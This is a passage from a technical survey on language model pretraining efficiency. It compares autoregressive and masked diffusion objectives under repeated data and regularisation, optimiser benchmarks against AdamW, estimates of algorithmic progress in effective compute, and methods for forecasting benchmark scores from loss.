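Diffusion's advantage probably comes from the many different prediction problems that masking creates from each text. This variety slows learning when every text is new, but it makes repeated passes over the same text less redundant. To test the idea, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained autoregressive models of 278 million parameters on the same text in several token orders. The loss fell as they added orders, and with 16 orders it came close to diffusion's loss after 100 passes.

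### Whether better regularisation removes the crossover

Both groups trained their models with a weight decay of 0.1, the usual setting. Weight decay is a form of regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training text too closely, and it works by shrinking the parameters slightly at every update. A setting of 0.1 is far too weak for autoregressive models that train on the same text many times.

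Kim and colleagues trained autoregressive models on 200 million tokens and tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. The best weight decay for their two largest models was 3.2, more than 30 times the usual value. With the standard recipe, the loss got no lower than about 3.75 nats, and the largest model did worse than the next largest. With tuned weight decay, the loss fell steadily with model size towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the estimated limit to 3.17.

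The standard recipe would need 2.29 and 5.17 times as much data to reach those two limits. The models Kim and colleagues actually trained achieved gains of 2.09 and 3.75 times. None were diffusion models, but the gains are similar to the threefold advantage that Ni and colleagues found for diffusion over a weakly regularised baseline.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the direct comparison. The table gives the losses of its 257-million-parameter models, trained on 100 million unique tokens.

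| Objective | Weight decay of 0.1 | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Masked diffusion (bound) | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Diffusion led by 0.28 nats with the usual weight decay, but the autoregressive model led by 0.06 nats with strong weight decay. The second result is roughly a tie, because 0.06 nats is about the difference between the bound and the exact loss in Wang and colleagues' masked diffusion models. Results at 140 million and 664 million parameters were similar.

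The comparison may still favour the autoregressive models, because Xu and colleagues tuned weight decay for them and used the same value for the diffusion models. Separate tuning might put diffusion ahead again. But if the losses are equal, autoregressive training is likely to need less compute, because the regularised models of Kim and colleagues trained for 8 or 16 passes over the data, compared with 500 for the best diffusion model in the earlier study.

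Autoregressive models may also get some of the benefit of masking, but the evidence is mixed. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that hiding some of the input tokens did not help, while Ni and colleagues found that it helped but left a gap with diffusion. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025), a model with masked inputs and an autoregressive loss had almost the same validation loss as full diffusion.

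Xu and colleagues combined masking with strong weight decay. They added a second next-token loss, calculated on a masked copy of each text, which lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317 nats. They estimate that this has the same effect as training on about 1.3 times as much unique data, although every training step requires two passes through the network instead of one.

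The Chinchilla formula, which treats model size and data separately, also fits repeated data poorly. Xu and colleagues trained five model sizes on 100 million to 400 million unique tokens and found that larger models gained more from extra data. They propose a formula in which size and data interact:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The constant ρ controls how sharply the limit on performance shifts from model size to data. Fitted to the three smaller datasets, the formula with ρ predicted the losses at 400 million tokens with a typical error of 0.006 nats, compared with 0.031 for Chinchilla's formula. Constants from a single-pass sweep are therefore unreliable for predicting the results of training on repeated text.

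### Optimiser gains at larger scale

Researchers often report that a new optimiser reaches the same loss as AdamW with about half the training. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens. At the smaller sizes, they tuned each optimiser separately, changing one setting at a time until no single change lowered the loss.

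Much of the reported advantage came from poorly tuned baselines. Many earlier studies had taken their AdamW settings from GPT-3. Correcting only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model of 100 million parameters. A new optimiser could appear twice as fast as AdamW just because its developers had tuned it and not AdamW.

Wen and colleagues found that no alternative optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, based on how many tokens they estimated AdamW would need to reach the same loss at the same model size. The fastest optimisers, including Muon and Soap, adjust each matrix of parameters as a whole, while AdamW scales the update to every parameter separately. Their advantage shrank from as much as 1.4 times in the smallest models to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Their extra calculations can add as much as 10% to each step, which would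 cancel most of the remaining advantage. At the largest size and token count, the model trained with Muon averaged 66.98% on benchmarks, compared with 67.15% for the one trained with AdamW.

Wen and colleagues used 16 runs to forecast that Muon would have a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and the Chinchilla number of tokens. In Held and colleagues' fits to the ratio of the losses, Muon also does relatively worse as compute grows.

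The decline may depend on the version of the optimiser. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) introduces a version of Muon that holds the overall size of each weight matrix fixed. At 1.2 billion parameters, this version was 20% to 30% faster than AdamW, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon, and its lead grew with longer training. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with it on 159 billion tokens, almost exactly the Chinchilla ratio, reached a loss 0.04 nats below the AdamW baseline. The researchers chose the settings for both large runs by hand, so unequal tuning could account for some of the difference.

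The best optimiser also depends on the number of tokens per parameter. Muon was best at up to four times the Chinchilla ratio, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. A sweep that compares optimisers only at the compute-optimal size would therefore favour Muon, even if the developer plans to train a small model for much longer. This could also affect comparisons of objectives, since masked diffusion models have a much higher optimal ratio than autoregressive ones at small budgets.

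### Effective compute

Forecasters often combine efficiency gains with growth in computing power by counting effective compute, which is a run's FLOPs multiplied by the efficiency of its methods relative to a reference method. If a new method needs a third of the compute that the reference method does, a run of 10^25 FLOPs using the new method counts as 3×10^25 effective FLOPs.

For a less efficient method, the forecaster divides the run's compute by the multiple instead. Block diffusion with blocks of 16 tokens had a compute multiple of about 6.3 at 10^20 FLOPs. If the multiple stayed the same, a diffusion run of 10^25 FLOPs would count as 1.6×10^24 autoregressive FLOPs. But extrapolations to that budget gave multiples from 4.5 to 52, depending on the assumed irreducible loss, so the run could count as anywhere from 1.9×10^23 to 2.2×10^24.

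*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of progress in effective compute. It uses published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older text collection. To these results it fits a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each token becomes more effective every year at a constant rate. Together, these gains doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, methods become 2.7 times as efficient in one year and about 20,000 times in ten.

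Using a single rate means assuming that a new method saves the same share of compute in small and large runs. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the scaling exponents could differ. Their preferred formula predicted held-out results slightly better, but several alternatives did almost as well. Their data could not clearly distinguish a constant multiple from one that grows with compute.

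### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of these gains by retraining old and new designs. In small models, most individual changes, such as better activation functions or ways of encoding a token's position, reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the move to transformers, together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. The separate reductions multiply to 21.7, so the improvements overlap.

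They then added estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers. This brought the total to about 76, far below the 22,000 they attribute to Ho and colleagues' estimate.

Most of the missing gain could come from changes that save more at larger budgets. The main one is the move from LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, to transformers. In the scaling experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer at a high loss and 29 times as much at a lower one. They extended these trends to 1.3×10^22 FLOPs, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

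| Change | Estimated compute saving at 1.3×10^22 FLOPs |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times |
| Kaplan's rule for model size to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times |
| All other changes | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the total. The exact numbers are very uncertain, partly because the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 10^17 FLOPs, so the forecast extends over roughly five orders of magnitude. Better tuning could also have improved the LSTMs, which researchers have rarely studied at scale. The two changes still made up most of the total when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction.

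When efficiency multiples depend on scale, the apparent speed of progress also depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. Even if their design never changes, their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it does not grow relative to a dense transformer, assuming experts give a constant twofold gain.

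*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple model to show what this means for forecasts. Let A be the quality of the available algorithms and T the training compute. The usual assumption is that capability equals A·T, so doubling A raises capability as much as doubling T. In the extreme alternative, capability equals min(A, T)·T, so once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't help until compute catches up. The paper also suggests that the historical pattern may have another cause, because growing compute led researchers to concentrate on methods for large runs. In that case, they might find more methods that help small runs if compute stopped growing.

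Better data may account for much of the remaining progress. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined publicly available training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with datasets from the same years. The researchers searched for the best model size at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs. Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOPs, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

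Changing both together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. This is much less than the 44 times obtained by multiplying the separate gains, which is another sign that efficiency gains overlap. It is also well below the 2.7 times a year that Ho and colleagues estimated. Over five years, their rate would compound to more than 140 times, compared with about 10 times at the lower rate.

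The experiment may understate progress at larger scales. Many changes to model design made large runs stable or affordable, a benefit that a small test cannot measure. But the benefit of carefully filtered data may shrink with scale, because large models have more capacity to spare and strict filtering leaves too little text for a long run.

Many compute multiples will probably fade as scale increases by many orders of magnitude. Some come from a small supply of especially good data that a larger run would exhaust. Others improve one skill that a larger model would learn anyway. A few disappear once the learning rate decays. One sceptical view is that only a compute multiple of about 1.5 per year survives a long extrapolation.

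Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data quality and a handful of scale-dependent changes may explain most of the measured efficiency gains, and that relaxing common assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. An efficiency multiple measured in an isoFLOP sweep can therefore reasonably inform forecasts near the tested budgets, but compounding many such multiples over a decade is likely to overestimate the total gain.

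### From loss to benchmark scores

Meta's two-step forecast for Llama 3, from compute to loss and from loss to benchmark score, follows what *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes as the traditional approach. For a multiple-choice test, the S-shaped curve in the second step often has this form:

accuracy = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(k(L − M)))

Here c is the score from guessing, M is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between guessing and perfect, and k sets the steepness.

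Suppose c is 25% and k is 5 per nat. A loss error of 0.024 nats, the size of the miss in Wang and colleagues' held-out autoregressive forecast, changes the predicted accuracy by about 2.3 percentage points near the middle of the curve. At a loss 0.6 nats higher, the same error changes it by only 0.4 points, and the model scores about 29%, barely better than guessing. Small models are often in this flat region, where their scores are little help in estimating M or k. Errors in those estimates then add to the error from the loss forecast.

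The second step also assumes that models with the same loss have the same abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that this is roughly true for models trained on the same data mixture, even when their sizes or architectures differ. But the relationship between loss and ability varies widely between tasks, and on some a lower loss does not always mean a higher score. The relationship is also less dependable when the data changes. In the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment, the NeoX recipe had a lower loss than GPT-2's on one dataset but a worse benchmark score at 10^19 FLOPs, although benchmark noise may explain this.

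When training data is repeated, a model's accuracy can improve even as its validation loss gets worse. Ni and colleagues trained an autoregressive model of 1 billion parameters on 1.5 billion unique tokens for 64 passes. Its validation loss began to rise, but its accuracy on multiple-choice tests kept improving. Accuracy on these tests depends only on how the likelihoods of the options compare. If the loss on the correct answer rises from 2.0 to 2.3 nats while the loss on a wrong one rises from 2.2 to 2.9, the model predicts both answers less well but favors the correct one more strongly. Diffusion can therefore overtake autoregressive training at a different point on benchmarks than on loss.

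*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to improve these forecasts by replacing the fixed curve with a neural network. It argues that averaging the loss over all tokens discards useful information and that no single curve suits every task. The network uses a model's past benchmark scores and its losses on individual tokens to predict how accuracy will change with further training. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves, and it also worked on model families not in its training data. But the network needs early results from a run, so it cannot forecast that run before training starts. Its average error is also large compared with the 3.6-point difference in benchmark accuracy between Wang and colleagues' autoregressive and masked diffusion models at 10^20 FLOPs.

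Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate each language model's ability, each question's difficulty, and how well each question separates strong models from weak ones. *Item Response Scaling Laws* fits the scaling law with these estimates instead of relying only on the average score.

Developers usually train a pretrained model further on instructions or human preferences, which can raise its benchmark scores considerably without changing its pretraining compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore forecasts the best score that models can reach at a given pretraining compute, rather than the average. Objectives may also differ in how much they gain from this later training, which could help explain why Duo, the uniform-state diffusion model, led on GSM8K despite its higher loss.
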